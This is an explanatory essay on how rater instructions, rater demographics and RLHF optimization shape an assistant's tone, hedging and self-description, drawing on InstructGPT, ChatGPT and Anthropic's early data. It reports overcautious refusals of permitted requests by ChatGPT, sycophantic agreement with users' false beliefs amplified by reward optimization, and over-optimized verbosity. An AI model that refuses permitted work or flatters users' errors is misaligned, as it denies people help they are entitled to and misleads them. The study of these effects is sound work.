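# How labeling instructions and rater pools shape an AI assistant's personality

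## How rater judgments become a model's manner

A chat assistant is a language model that a company has trained to answer people in conversation. Assistants differ in manner: one is cheerful, another is so careful that it is vague, and most have a stock way of explaining that they are machines. Part of the training that shapes this manner relies on raters (also called labelers, annotators, crowdworkers or contractors), whom developers pay to write example answers and judge the model's own. Raters follow labeling instructions, a written guide to what counts as a good answer. It is hard to determine how much of an assistant's personality comes from the raters and their instructions, because the developer has also trained the model on a huge amount of text that raters neither wrote nor judged.

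Three traits are concrete enough to trace. *Tone* is the attitude toward the user that an answer's wording conveys. "Great question! Let's work through it together" is warm but adds no information. *Hedging* means expressing uncertainty, qualifying a claim or declining to commit to an answer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, the model replied that there was "no way to accurately predict what will happen", though the researchers thought the pumpkin would probably explode. *Self-description* is what an assistant says about its nature, feelings, opinions and experiences, as in "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions." The traits overlap. In reply to a political question, that last sentence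 is also a hedge, and its tone is rather cold.

### From web text to a chat assistant

Training begins with pretraining, which doesn't involve raters. A developer has the model predict the next word over huge collections of text, much of it from the internet. The model can then continue a page in almost any voice. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) points out that the model will also reproduce the harmful and biased speech in its data.

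Raters next write demonstrations, which are example answers that the model learns to imitate. OpenAI trained InstructGPT on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, and raters had written most of those prompts too. A rater's taste shapes the model most plainly at this stage, because the model can copy habits such as opening each answer with a pleasantry.

Next, the developer collects preference comparisons, in which the model produces several answers to one prompt and a rater ranks them. Ouyang and colleagues had raters rank four to nine answers per prompt, and a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons. They collected rankings for about 33,000 prompts and, to save money, had only one rater judge most comparisons. Raters can express less of their own taste here than in demonstrations, because they can only rank the phrasing the model produces. If all nine answers hedge, no ranking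 of them can reward a blunt reply.

The developer uses these rankings to train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a single score, r, and whose job is to predict which of two answers a rater would prefer:

`P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) - r(B))`

The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + exp(-x)), turns the difference between answer A's score and answer B's score into the probability that a rater will pick A. Equal scores give 50%, and a one-point lead for A gives about 73%. Equivalently, the difference in scores is the natural logarithm of the odds that a rater will pick A. Statisticians call this the Bradley-Terry model. It doesn't separate accuracy from charm, so if raters prefer answers with some feature, for whatever reason, answers with that feature score higher.

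Ouyang and colleagues tested how closely such a score follows the raters behind it. They split their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the preferences of the raters they had trained on 72.4% of the time and those of the left-out group 69.6% of the time. Raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time. So the score mostly tracked a taste that the raters shared, and individual quirks had little effect. But all five groups came from the same team, which OpenAI had chosen partly for its taste.

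OpenAI screened candidate labelers before anyone labeled a training example. It had them rank sample answers and flag sensitive passages, compared the results with the researchers' own labels, and set a soft cutoff of 75% agreement on each test. The researchers also graded the candidates' written answers to sensitive prompts, with a soft cutoff of 6 out of 7, and made the final choice subjectively. Still, this process may have excluded candidates with good judgment but a different taste in writing. The researchers' preferences could therefore shape the dataset through both the labeling instructions and the hiring.

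### How a slight preference becomes a habit

The last step is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The developer trains the model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, and subtracts a penalty from the score when the model drifts from its starting point (usually the version from the demonstration stage). Although raters do no work at this stage, it is the one that can turn their mild leanings into fixed habits in the model.

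The quantity to maximize is the average reward minus beta times the drift. Drift here means the average, over the answers the model now gives, of log(p(y)/p0(y)), where p0(y) is the probability that the starting model gives answer y and p(y) is the probability after training. This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL for short. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another can no longer raise the total, and that holds only if r(y) - beta × log(p(y)/p0(y)) has the same value for every answer. Solving for the probability gives a result that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, use as their starting point:

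`p*(y) is proportional to p0(y) × exp(r(y) / beta)`

Each answer's original probability is multiplied by a factor that grows with its score. Beta sets how steeply that factor grows. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that a large beta strongly penalizes drift from the original model, while a small one allows more aggressive pursuit of reward.

Suppose raters choosing between otherwise equally good answers prefer the one with a stylistic trait, such as an upbeat opening, 55% of the time. The reward gap is only ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. If 10% of the starting model's answers have the trait, the odds are 1 to 9, and training to the optimum multiplies those odds by exp(0.20/beta). At beta = 0.2, the factor is about 2.7, and the share of upbeat answers rises from 10% to about 23%. At beta = 0.02, the value OpenAI used for InstructGPT, the factor is about 22,800, and the share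 passes 99%.

| Beta | Factor on the odds | Final share, starting from 10% | Final share, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 12% | 1.2% |
| 0.2 | 2.7 | 23% | 2.7% |
| 0.02 | about 22,800 | over 99% | over 99% |

The raters are the same in every row. They disagree almost half the time about whether the trait is good, yet at the lowest beta the model nearly always displays it. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) proves that without the penalty, the optimal model gives the highest-scoring answer with probability one. The last column shows how much the starting model matters under a strong penalty. At beta = 0.2, a trait that was rare before RLHF is still rare after it.

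A leaning affects the model's manner only if many raters share it. If one rater likes exclamation marks and another loathes them, the two preferences roughly cancel as comparisons accumulate. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that raters tired or distressed by the work may come to reward different answers. They show that if this shift goes in one direction for long enough, averaging does not remove it, even when raters work independently. They propose a way to test this hypothesis but present no evidence that the shift has happened in any particular model. The same arithmetic applies to any shared leaning, whether it comes from the instructions, the hiring or the raters' backgrounds.

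Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) give better evidence for the amplification itself in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, though for a different trait, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. They took a set of factual questions that each included a wrong suggestion from the user. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. They next sampled several answers to each prompt and kept only the highest-scoring one, as a simple substitute for further training. As the number of samples grew, agreement with the user's error rose on the prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher and fell on the others.

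The direction of the reward gap predicted the direction of the change, as the formula implies. However, the researchers had told the model either to agree with the false claim or to correct it when producing the 128 scored answers, and ordinary answers may be less clear-cut. The test also covered only agreement with false claims, not cheerful openings or disclaimers.

Shapira and colleagues complicate the 55% example. Under weak optimization, the reward gap depends on the average log odds across pairs, so a trait can win most comparisons narrowly, lose a few very badly, and end up with a lower average reward. Under strong optimization, a few extremely high-scoring answers can dominate instead. A developer who knew only the overall preference rate could therefore guess wrong about whether optimization would strengthen or weaken the trait.

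The 99% figure is not a forecast for InstructGPT, because real training stops short of the optimum. OpenAI ran 256,000 training episodes over about 31,000 distinct prompts, or roughly eight answers per prompt, which is a small sample of what a model could write. It also mixed in more training on pretraining text to recover performance the model had lost on standard language tests. According to *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), developers also often adjust beta during training to keep the drift near a target, and such a run need not resemble the optimum for any beta chosen in advance.

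Other practices have the opposite effect. Some developers train in rounds and reset the reference, so that each round measures drift from the previous round's model. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that k such rounds have the same optimum as one round with beta divided by k, so ten rounds at 0.2 would in theory equal one round at 0.02. In the paper's experiments, resets and a lower beta gave equivalent reward model scores, but resets gave a significantly higher true reward.

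Reward scales also differ between systems. Adding a constant to every score changes nothing, because only differences between scores matter, but doubling every score has the same effect on the optimum as halving beta. A beta of 0.02 may therefore describe quite different amounts of pressure in two companies' papers. The formula can show that a small shared preference can become a dominant habit, but showing that this happened in a given assistant would require knowing its reward gap, reward scale, beta and training schedule.

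Raters' leanings also reach the assistant when developers skip the reward model. Direct Preference Optimization, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, trains the assistant directly on the rankings, using the formula above to rewrite the reward in terms of the model's own probabilities. It aims at the same optimum as training with a reward model, and the assistant still learns whatever leaning the rankings contain.

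### Whose judgment a rater gives

A rater's click on "A is better" can mean different things. Coyne, of the University of Toronto, distinguishes three roles that raters may play, and which role they play affects who deserves the credit or blame for an assistant's personality.

On the *extension* model, raters decide cases that the designers have no time to decide themselves. Raters should answer as the designers would, and the designers may overrule any answer they dislike. On the *evidence* model, a rater's judgment is independent evidence about a fact, such as whether a medication dose is correct, or about a community's opinion, such as whether most people would find a joke offensive. On the *authority* model, raters have standing to decide how the system should behave because they are a random or representative sample of the public and the designers have given them some power. Like a legislature's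 authority, theirs doesn't depend on their decisions being correct.

Raters can serve as extensions of the designers, as sources of evidence, or as authorities, and each role calls for a different way of choosing and managing them. Designers who want extensions should hire people who agree with them, check labels against their own, and ask questions such as "Which best fits company policy?" Designers who want evidence about facts need expert raters, while those who want evidence about public opinion need a representative pool. If raters are authorities, it makes little sense to dismiss them for disagreeing with the designers or with each other. Coyne considers it flatly inconsistent to treat raters as both extensions and authorities, because screening them for agreement destroys the independence that their authority depends on.

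If raters are extensions of the people who write the instructions and hire them, the assistant's manner belongs mainly to those people, and a different set of equally obedient raters should produce much the same assistant. If raters supply evidence about public taste, or exercise authority, the make-up of the rater pool should affect the result. Coyne classes InstructGPT's raters as extensions, citing its developers' statement that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". Coyne classes the raters for Anthropic's early assistant work and DeepMind's Sparrow as sources of evidence.

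Coyne's classification is not clear-cut. OpenAI also asked candidates which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge for offensive speech, a question that fits the evidence model better. And raters told to pick answers that are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" have to guess whether to apply the company's standard, the public's, or their own. Coyne thinks many labels therefore mix all three, and that this may partly explain why raters don't agree more often, though Ouyang and colleagues called their own 73% agreement "quite high". The classification also relies on how developers described and designed their pipelines, which is only indirect evidence of what raters were thinking, and Coyne calls for experiments on how much instructions affect annotators.

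For tone, Coyne recommends treating raters as extensions of the developer, perhaps with some evidence about what customers like, because there is no correct level of enthusiasm and a company's reputation is affected by how its product talks. Hedging and self-description are harder to classify. Whether a claim deserves a qualifier depends partly on how well established it is, so a knowledgeable rater may notice something the designers missed. Whether an assistant has feelings looks like a question of fact, but neither the raters nor the people who hired them have much expertise on it. In practice a developer can decide what the assistant should say, and the raters are then extensions again.

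With AI feedback, a model makes the preference judgments instead of a person, usually by following a written list of principles. The principles reflect the judgment of the designers who chose them, but, as Coyne notes, the model's interpretation of the words comes from its pretraining data. Internet text can therefore influence the reward as well as the starting model.

The claim to test is that the assistant's personality came from the labeling instructions and the raters who applied them. Competing explanations are that it came from the pretraining text, the prompts that developers trained on, or the range of answers that raters had to choose from.

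## OpenAI's 2022 instructions for InstructGPT and ChatGPT

InstructGPT is a good first test of that claim because OpenAI published some of its instructions to raters, a survey of who the raters were, and its researchers' guess about why the model hedged so much. OpenAI used nearly the same method to train ChatGPT, which it released in late 2022. A few months after the release, it published some of the guidelines behind that model too.

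Ouyang and colleagues published an excerpt of the InstructGPT instructions from the version that raters used to grade finished models in the final evaluations, and no model was trained on those grades. The raters who produced the training data had worked from earlier versions, which OpenAI kept amending as its researchers found confusing or inconsistent passages. Those raters put helpfulness to the user first, while evaluation raters put truthfulness and harmlessness first, which the researchers described as "what we really care about". The researchers had postponed the question of when a model should refuse a request, partly because they feared that a model trained to refuse would start turning down innocuous ones.

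A clause in the excerpt is therefore good evidence of what OpenAI wanted from an answer, but weaker evidence of what any training rater had read.

### Tone, hedging and self-description in the printed excerpt

The excerpt lists examples of good behavior under three headings (helpful, truthful and harmless), and several concern tone. Helpful outputs use clear language, don't ramble or run on too long, don't repeat information from the question, and don't assume that the reader is American, so "football" need not mean American football. Harmless outputs treat people with kindness, respect and consideration, avoid abusive or threatening language, and include sex or violence only if the user asked for it. A curt, flat reply could meet all these conditions. OpenAI did not ask for enthusiasm, humor, compliments or friendly openings, so the excerpt can't explain why an assistant would sound cheerful.

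The instructions leave the most room for personality near the end. In borderline cases, raters were to ask which output they would rather receive from "a customer assistant who is trying to help you". The question suggests a manner (polite, patient, slow to argue, unlikely to volunteer opinions) without describing it, and raters in the Philippines and the United States may picture such an assistant differently. Raters also marked outputs that were inappropriate for a customer assistant, and they did so less often for InstructGPT than for GPT-3, the model that OpenAI had started from. GPT-3 often failed to attempt the task, though, so this improvement may have little to do with manner.

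OpenAI's customers also influenced tone, because most of the prompts used in the comparisons came from them. The researchers published sample prompts they had written to resemble real ones. In one, an AI described as "helpful, creative, clever, and very friendly" introduces itself as an AI created by OpenAI. Another features Marv, a chatbot that answers questions reluctantly and sarcastically. A rater who followed the instructions would have to prefer a sarcastic reply from Marv. To that extent, the training rewarded the model for playing whatever character the customer had specified.

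Ouyang and colleagues gave GPT-3 and InstructGPT the beginnings of sentences, some of them offensive, and measured how toxic the continuations were. When the prompt also asked for a respectful continuation, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that request the advantage disappeared, and when the researchers asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's output was much more toxic than GPT-3's. These results also fit training that put helpfulness first and so rewarded doing as the user asked. If the raters had made kindness a fixed trait, InstructGPT should have been less toxic than GPT-3 even without the request.

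The instructions discourage hedging in some cases and encourage it in others. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the output should say that she never did, rather than "It's not totally clear." Raters should also favor an output that answers the question a user meant to ask, even if the user asked it badly. But they should penalize claims of doubtful authenticity and bad real-world advice, and welcome a request for clarification when an instruction is too confusing to follow.

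Under the excerpt's rule, raters should prefer a more helpful output to a more truthful or harmless one only if it is *much* more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and outside "high stakes" areas such as loan applications, therapy, and medical or legal advice. Suppose a user asks whether two painkillers are safe to take together. One answer gives clear, useful directions with a small error in the dose, and the other sends the user to a pharmacist. The second should win because the question is medical, however much more useful the first is. The question about the cannonball and the pumpkin is low stakes, and the blunt answer is both more helpful and probably correct, so it should beat a paragraph about unpredictable factors. An assistant that followed the excerpt to the letter would hedge on medical questions and answer questions like the pumpkin one plainly. Training raters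 put helpfulness first, so they had even less reason to reward vague answers to such low-stakes questions.

The excerpt contains no guidance on whether a model may claim feelings or how it should explain what it is. Raters filled in a form for each output, giving it an overall score from 1 to 7 and answering eleven yes-or-no questions, including whether it expressed an opinion and whether it expressed a moral judgment. OpenAI didn't tell raters in the excerpt that either was a fault, but only one of the other nine questions is about something good (whether the output met the constraints in the instruction). The rest cover problems such as made-up facts, harmful advice and the denigration of a protected class.

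Raters completed this form, which listed opinions alongside hallucinations, before they ranked the outputs. This could have nudged them toward answers without opinions, but nobody tested the effect. OpenAI trained the reward model on the rankings, not on the form. Expressions of opinion and moral judgment were too rare in the outputs for the researchers to find significant differences between models. Few prompts asked for either. Raters marked 7.7% of the training prompts for comparisons as requests for opinionated content and 1.1% as requests for a moral judgment.

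### About 40 contractors

OpenAI hired its raters through Upwork, a freelancing website, and Scale AI, a vendor that supplies labeled data. Besides the three screening tests described earlier, OpenAI asked candidates which topics or cultural groups they could judge for offensive speech. It added this question because it wanted a team that could spot offense across a broad range of areas but could not, for legal reasons, hire by demographic category.

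The researchers kept the team small so that they could talk to it. The contractors worked full-time, went through onboarding, and asked about difficult cases in a chat room they shared with the researchers. This suggests that much of the guidance never appeared in the written instructions. When a rater asked whether a vague answer was better than a wrong one, an OpenAI researcher replied where the other raters could read it.

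The training raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time (±1.5 points). To check whether the model pleased only the people who had trained it, OpenAI hired a second group of raters from the same vendors, who skipped the screening and produced no training data. They agreed with one another 77.3% of the time (±1.3 points). The raters who had been screened for agreement with the researchers therefore agreed with one another less often than the unscreened raters did, though the second group may have judged easier comparisons.

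A rough model shows what these percentages mean. Assume that every comparison has one answer that raters tend to favor, and that each rater independently picks it with probability q. Two raters agree if both pick it or both miss it:

`agreement = q² + (1 - q)²`

Agreement of 72.6% gives a q of about 84%, and 77.3% gives about 87%. Raters presumably agree almost always when one answer is plainly wrong, and much less often when two acceptable answers differ only in warmth or caution, so the average probably overstates how often they agreed about manner.

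The held-out raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the training raters did, which is evidence that the model had not merely learned the quirks of 40 people. It is weak evidence about personality, because the raters were judging overall quality, and InstructGPT's advantage in following instructions was large enough to outweigh any difference in tone. The same vendors also supplied both groups, and an unrelated population might have ranked the answers differently.

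OpenAI also sent its raters a voluntary, anonymous survey, and 19 of them answered, or about half the team. The figures for nationality only make sense if 18 people answered that question, which means that the 22% who were Filipino were four people. Another four were Bangladeshi and three were American. Albania, Brazil, Canada, Colombia, India, Uruguay and Zimbabwe had one each. (None of the 18 was Nigerian, which matters for the dispute over the word "delve" in a later section, though the half of the team that did not respond may have included Nigerians.)

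Ouyang and colleagues described the raters as mostly from the United States or Southeast Asia. Only seven of the 18 who gave a nationality fit that description. It seems to be based on the ethnicity question, in which ten of 19 raters chose "Southeast Asian". The reported categories don't include South Asian, so some of the Bangladeshi raters probably chose the nearest option. If so, the team was more South Asian and less Southeast Asian than the paper suggests.

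Of the 19 labelers who answered the survey, 14 were under 35 and 17 had a university degree, including seven with a master's. Nine were men, eight were women, and one chose "nonbinary / other". All 19 agreed that the instructions made clear what to do, 18 found the work enjoyable and engaging, and 17 thought the pay was fair. Six called the task repetitive and seven disagreed.

### Thousands of prompts and very short answers

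Raters and customers contributed to different parts of the training data.

| Training stage | Prompts | Written by raters | Sent by customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 |
| Preference comparisons | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 |
| RLHF | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 |

Most of the demonstrations were very short, which limited how much of a rater's personality they could pass on to the model. Half of those written for the contractors' own prompts had 18 tokens or fewer (a token is a word or a piece of one, so this is about a dozen words), which left hardly any room for a warm opening or a disclaimer. The median for customers' prompts was 39 tokens. Many of the contractors' prompts consisted of an instruction and several worked examples, and OpenAI built multiple training items from one such set by sampling different examples. The raters therefore produced fewer separate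 pieces of writing than the 11,295 prompts suggest.

InstructGPT's manner in longer answers must then come more from the comparisons, or from pretraining, than from imitating the raters' prose. Chat was a minor part of the comparisons too, making up 8.4% of the customers' prompts, against 45.6% for generating text such as stories and advertisements.

### The researchers' explanation for the hedging

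Ouyang and colleagues noticed that InstructGPT sometimes answered a simple question by saying it had no single answer and listing several possibilities, even when the context made one answer fairly clear. They suspected this was "partly because we instruct labelers to reward epistemic humility", meaning a model's admission of the limits of its knowledge. Raters may then have tended to reward hedged answers, and the reward model learned to do the same.

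This is a rare case of a developer tracing a trait to a particular instruction, and the mechanism is plausible. Raters can spot a qualifier more easily than they can check whether it is warranted, which takes knowledge and time. A reward model also detects qualifiers more easily than it evaluates them, so it may learn to associate phrases such as "there are many factors" with high rankings. RLHF can then turn a small advantage for such phrases into a habit.

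The evidence that an instruction about epistemic humility made InstructGPT hedge is thin. The researchers noticed the hedging while using the model, and the paper gives no count of how often InstructGPT hedged compared with GPT-3 or with the model trained only on demonstrations. They picked the prompts in their published examples to illustrate the problem. The printed excerpt of the instructions doesn't mention epistemic humility, and its Clinton example discourages needless doubt, so the instruction they suspected must have come from another part or version of the guidance. To test this, OpenAI could have had raters judge the same outputs with and without the humility instruction, trained a model on each set of judgments, and compared how often the models hedged. The researchers called for more study of how different instructions affect the labels and the model's behavior.

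Another of their examples complicates this explanation. Asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT replied that there was "no clear answer to this question", offered several theories from unnamed experts, and left the matter to each individual. The researchers treated the reply as a failure to notice a false premise, and attributed it to a shortage of prompts with false premises in the training data. But the reply is also nearly the same hedge that the Clinton clause forbids. If the researchers are right, a clause in the instructions has little effect unless raters see enough cases to which it applies.

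InstructGPT also tended to hold back on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. When the researchers told the models to reply "I have no comment" unless they were completely certain, InstructGPT tended to give truthful but uninformative answers, and GPT-3 was worse at this. The result could mean that InstructGPT had learned to be cautious, or only that it had become better at following instructions.

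Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the model had learned the preferences of the researchers and customers as well as the raters. The raters worked for pay, under instructions from the people paying them, and the researchers settled the edge cases. Customers supplied most of the prompts, and OpenAI had picked those customers from a waiting list that began with its own employees' contacts. The people who would use the customers' products had no direct say. Raters also couldn't see the setting in which a prompt or an answer would appear. If they didn't know whether a customer was building a tutoring program or a joke bot, they had little to go on except the request itself and the imaginary customer assistant. The researchers did not claim that any of these groups was the right source of preferences, and they thought it impossible to train one system that suited everyone.

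### ChatGPT's habits at launch

OpenAI (2022) described a similar process in the post that introduced ChatGPT, except that the raters, whom it called AI trainers, wrote whole conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant. Greetings, apologies and questions about the assistant itself come up naturally in conversation, so writing whole conversations gave the raters more influence over personality than writing a 12-word demonstration did. The trainers could also use suggestions written by a model, so some of the assistant's phrasing may have come from that model. OpenAI mixed the new conversations with the InstructGPT data, which it converted into dialogue form.

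OpenAI's launch post for ChatGPT listed as limitations that the model was often too wordy and overused certain phrases, "such as restating that it's a language model trained by OpenAI". OpenAI blamed over-optimization and the trainers' preference for "longer answers that look more comprehensive". In the InstructGPT excerpt, the company had told raters to favor answers that were not overly long. If ChatGPT's trainers had similar instructions, they rewarded length anyway. The post does not include their instructions, so this is conjecture, but the trainers' reported preference is a more direct sign of raters' own influence than anything in the InstructGPT paper.

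A preference among raters for long answers explains ChatGPT's wordiness better than its habit of saying it is a language model, because that preference would reward almost any extra sentence. Raters could reward this particular sentence only if it was already fairly common among the candidate answers. It could have come from a trainer's demonstration, a model-written suggestion or a customer's prompt.

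OpenAI also described a problem with hedging that better instructions alone might not solve. The ideal answer depends on the model's knowledge, but trainers write demonstrations from their own. A trainer who confidently answers a question that the model can't answer trains it to guess confidently, and by the same logic, one who writes "I don't know" when the model could answer trains it to hold back. Human raters can't tell which questions the model can answer. OpenAI reported that training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions that it could answer correctly.

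In one example, ChatGPT handled a false premise better than InstructGPT. Asked about Christopher Columbus's arrival in the US in 2015, InstructGPT described how excited he was to be there. ChatGPT pointed out that Columbus had died in 1506, then described how he might have reacted. OpenAI did not identify which change in the data or the instructions produced the improvement, and one chosen example does not show how reliable it was.

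### The reviewer guidelines on contested topics

By February 2023, conservative commentators were accusing ChatGPT of liberal bias. OpenAI responded with *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023), a blog post that described how it guided its raters, whom it called reviewers, and linked to a portion of their guidelines. The guidance ranged from specific instructions, such as not completing requests for illegal content, to general ones, such as "avoid taking a position on controversial topics". OpenAI could not foresee every question, so it described a few categories, had reviewers rate outputs for sample prompts, and relied on the model to generalize. It also met with the reviewers weekly to answer questions and clarify the guidance.

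Kopytoff (2023) reported in *'I can't answer that'*, an article for Fortune, that the guidelines were dated July 2022 but that OpenAI had updated them in December based on what it learned from ChatGPT's launch. They were therefore not quite the guidelines that had shaped the model at launch, and a clause in them could be a cause of ChatGPT's early behavior or a reaction to it.

The Verge's *As conservatives criticize ‘woke AI,’ here are ChatGPT’s rules* reproduced the advice on "culture war" topics, which included abortion, homosexuality and transgender rights. The assistant should offer to describe the viewpoints of people and movements, and break loaded questions into simpler factual ones. It should not side with a political party or judge a group as good or bad. It should generally write an argument for a position when a user asks for one, unless the position is inflammatory or dangerous.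 OpenAI defined such positions as those promoting things that led to massive loss of life, such as genocide, slavery or terrorist attacks. Even then, the assistant may describe the arguments of historical people and movements, though not in its own voice.

These rules bear on all three traits. They favor a detached tone on contested subjects, since the assistant reports what other people think. They also call for a kind of hedging, in which the assistant surveys viewpoints instead of giving a verdict. But they restrict hedging too. In one example from the guidelines, a user wants an argument for using more fossil fuels, and the assistant should provide it "without qualifiers".

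Reviewers first had to decide whether a topic was contested, and in making that decision they could find the guidelines in conflict with the older InstructGPT clause about false premises. The Verge raised the example of climate change, where the scientific consensus is that humans are the cause but many right-wing outlets disagree. A reviewer who treats this as a factual matter should reward an answer that corrects the denial, while one who treats it as a culture-war topic should reward an answer that describes both sides.

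The guidelines on refusals were brief. According to Kopytoff, if a user asked for pornography, the assistant was to reply "I can't answer that." It was also to decline hate speech, the glorification of violence, and attempts to influence the political process.

ChatGPT did not always follow these rules. The Verge reported that it had refused to write arguments for using more fossil fuels, although the rules called for it to fulfill that request. It had also given an unhedged moral verdict that using a racial slur is never permissible, even to disarm a nuclear bomb. *Is ChatGPT 'woke'?* (2023) reported that ChatGPT refused to write a poem about Donald Trump's positive attributes, saying it was not programmed to produce "partisan, biased or political" content, but wrote admiringly about Joe Biden, calling him "a leader with a heart so true". The refusal went well beyond "I can't answer that"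 by including an account of the model's own programming.

The instructions may still have had an effect. A general rule against taking positions, or the ban on influencing politics, could have led reviewers to reward refusals, and the model could have generalized too far from those rewards. That would explain the Trump refusal but not the praise for Biden, which the same rules should also have discouraged. Reviewers may have applied the rules unevenly, or the difference may have come from how the pretraining text portrayed the two men. Semafor's *ChatGPT's creators can't figure out why it won't talk about Trump* described OpenAI's staff as scrambling to work out the cause.

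OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT sometimes wrongly refused requests, and it said that reviewers were not to favor any political group. It called any bias that emerged anyway a bug, not a feature. It promised reviewers clearer instructions about bias and controversial figures. It also called the reviewers themselves another potential source of bias and said it was working to share aggregated demographic information about them. CIO Dive quoted a further statement that OpenAI wanted to share its guidelines openly but worried about users "gaming" its systems, which may be one reason it released only a portion of them.

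OpenAI's published advice on contested topics doesn't include the disclaimer that became ChatGPT's best-known phrase. When the GDELT Project, which monitors news coverage around the world, asked ChatGPT whether Barack Obama was a reliable source, the answer began "As an AI language model, I don't have personal opinions" and then said that people had widely regarded him as reliable. The rule against taking sides gives reviewers a reason to like that opening, but it doesn't explain the wording, because an answer could also follow the rule by describing the viewpoints without mentioning the assistant.

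In *Comparison Labeling Instructions* (2023), the researcher Nathan Lambert adapted part of OpenAI's public InstructGPT guidelines for a different labeling project. He dropped the ordering of truthfulness, harmlessness and helpfulness and asked raters to compare two chatbot answers on a scale from 1 to 8 according to which was more helpful, meaning "whatever answer you personally find more useful". He also removed the imaginary customer assistant, and raters were left to decide most of what a good answer sounds like. By contrast, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024), based partly on its earlier RLHF documentation, gave data labelers and researchers a much fuller account of the behavior the company wanted from its models.

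## Anthropic's 2022 helpful and harmless data

OpenAI hired raters who agreed with its researchers and gave them detailed rules for comparing answers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude assistants, collected its first large set of preference comparisons in nearly the opposite way. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) wrote that they didn't aim to define "helpful" or "harmless" and mostly let crowdworkers interpret the words themselves. They hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would make up for lighter checking. If raters' taste can shape an assistant's manner, it had more room to do so here than at OpenAI. Anthropic also published comparisons from the project, known as HH-RLHF, so outsiders can study what the raters preferred.

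### Two collections with opposite tasks

Workers chatted with the model and could ask for help with any text-based task. The model gave two answers at each turn. The worker marked which was more helpful and honest, and how strongly they preferred it, then continued the conversation from that answer. A conversation usually yielded about four comparisons. Anthropic discarded the comparisons with the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally, so a fairly mild preference for friendlier phrasing could count as much as the rejection of a dangerous falsehood.

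Anthropic collected the harmlessness data separately, through red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its faults. Workers tried to make the model say offensive things or help with a crime, and at each turn picked the more harmful answer. Anthropic counted the other answer as the better one. So the red-teaming conversations tended to get worse as they went on, unlike the helpfulness conversations, which tended to improve.

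| Source of the answers | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| The starting model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| The highest-scoring of several answers (usually 16) from the starting model | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Models after RLHF, updated about weekly for five weeks | 22,000 | 0 |

The helpfulness and harmlessness data rewarded conflicting behavior. When Bai and colleagues trained a reward model on only one of the two, it did much worse than chance on the other. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness data usually gave a higher score to the answer that a red-teamer had marked as harmful. Large reward models trained on a mixture did well on both.

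### Who did the rating

Most of the workers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a website that pays people a set amount for each small task. Anthropic invited workers in the United States who held MTurk's "Master" qualification. It also tried workers from other countries, but spot checks suggested that their data was considerably worse. The researchers did not study this difference systematically. Anthropic hired other workers by the hour through Upwork, a freelancing site that OpenAI had also used. The MTurk workers were faster and produced about 80% of the data.

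The researchers looked at the most prolific workers instead of testing everyone. These roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data, or around 4% each on average. The researchers kept those whose dialogues were sophisticated and varied, because they guessed that people who wrote well and raised interesting subjects would also judge answers well. They did not filter anyone by agreement on the choices themselves. If the 4% share held for all 162,000 comparisons, each of these people made about 6,500 choices. With so few people making so many of the choices, one person's preference for brisk answers or bulleted lists could have had a substantial effect on the data.

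The select group later had about 30 people, half of them from Upwork. Anthropic talked to them daily on Slack, where it announced tasks and discussed difficult cases. Some of the guidance was therefore informal, as it was at OpenAI. A second, larger group from MTurk mainly did red-teaming.

Both groups answered an anonymous survey. Of the 28 select workers who replied, 15 were men, 19 were white, 23 were between 25 and 44, three were 45 or older, and 20 had at least a college degree. Of the 115 who replied from the larger group, 94 were white and 45 were 45 or older. The people who mostly judged harm were therefore older and more often white than those who mostly judged help. Both groups were very different from OpenAI's contractors, only three of whom reported being American. The published results cover gender, sexual orientation, age, ethnicity, education and disability, but not politics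 or religion, which might matter more when a person rates an answer about abortion.

When Bai and colleagues asked the trained model whether two men should be allowed to marry, it disclaimed any opinion and then explained the law in the US states. They thought this focus on America was likely a result of training "in English by US-based crowdworkers". That is plausible, but English text on the web also contains a lot about American law and politics, so pretraining could have had the same effect.

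The researchers later compared their own choices with the workers' on about 320 examples. The two groups agreed about 63% of the time, which the researchers called poor. Under the rough model applied earlier to OpenAI's raters, this means that people picked the favored answer about 75% of the time, compared with 84% for OpenAI's training raters. The agreement rate can't show whether Anthropic's workers had different tastes from the researchers or made noisier choices.

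### What the instructions did ask for

Anthropic told workers that "lying isn't helpful" and that they should reward only answers that were both helpful and honest. Bai and colleagues presented their approach as otherwise hands-off, but they also gave workers on the helpfulness task a link to a page of expanded instructions. The published excerpts cover all three traits and are much more specific about self-description than the InstructGPT excerpt.

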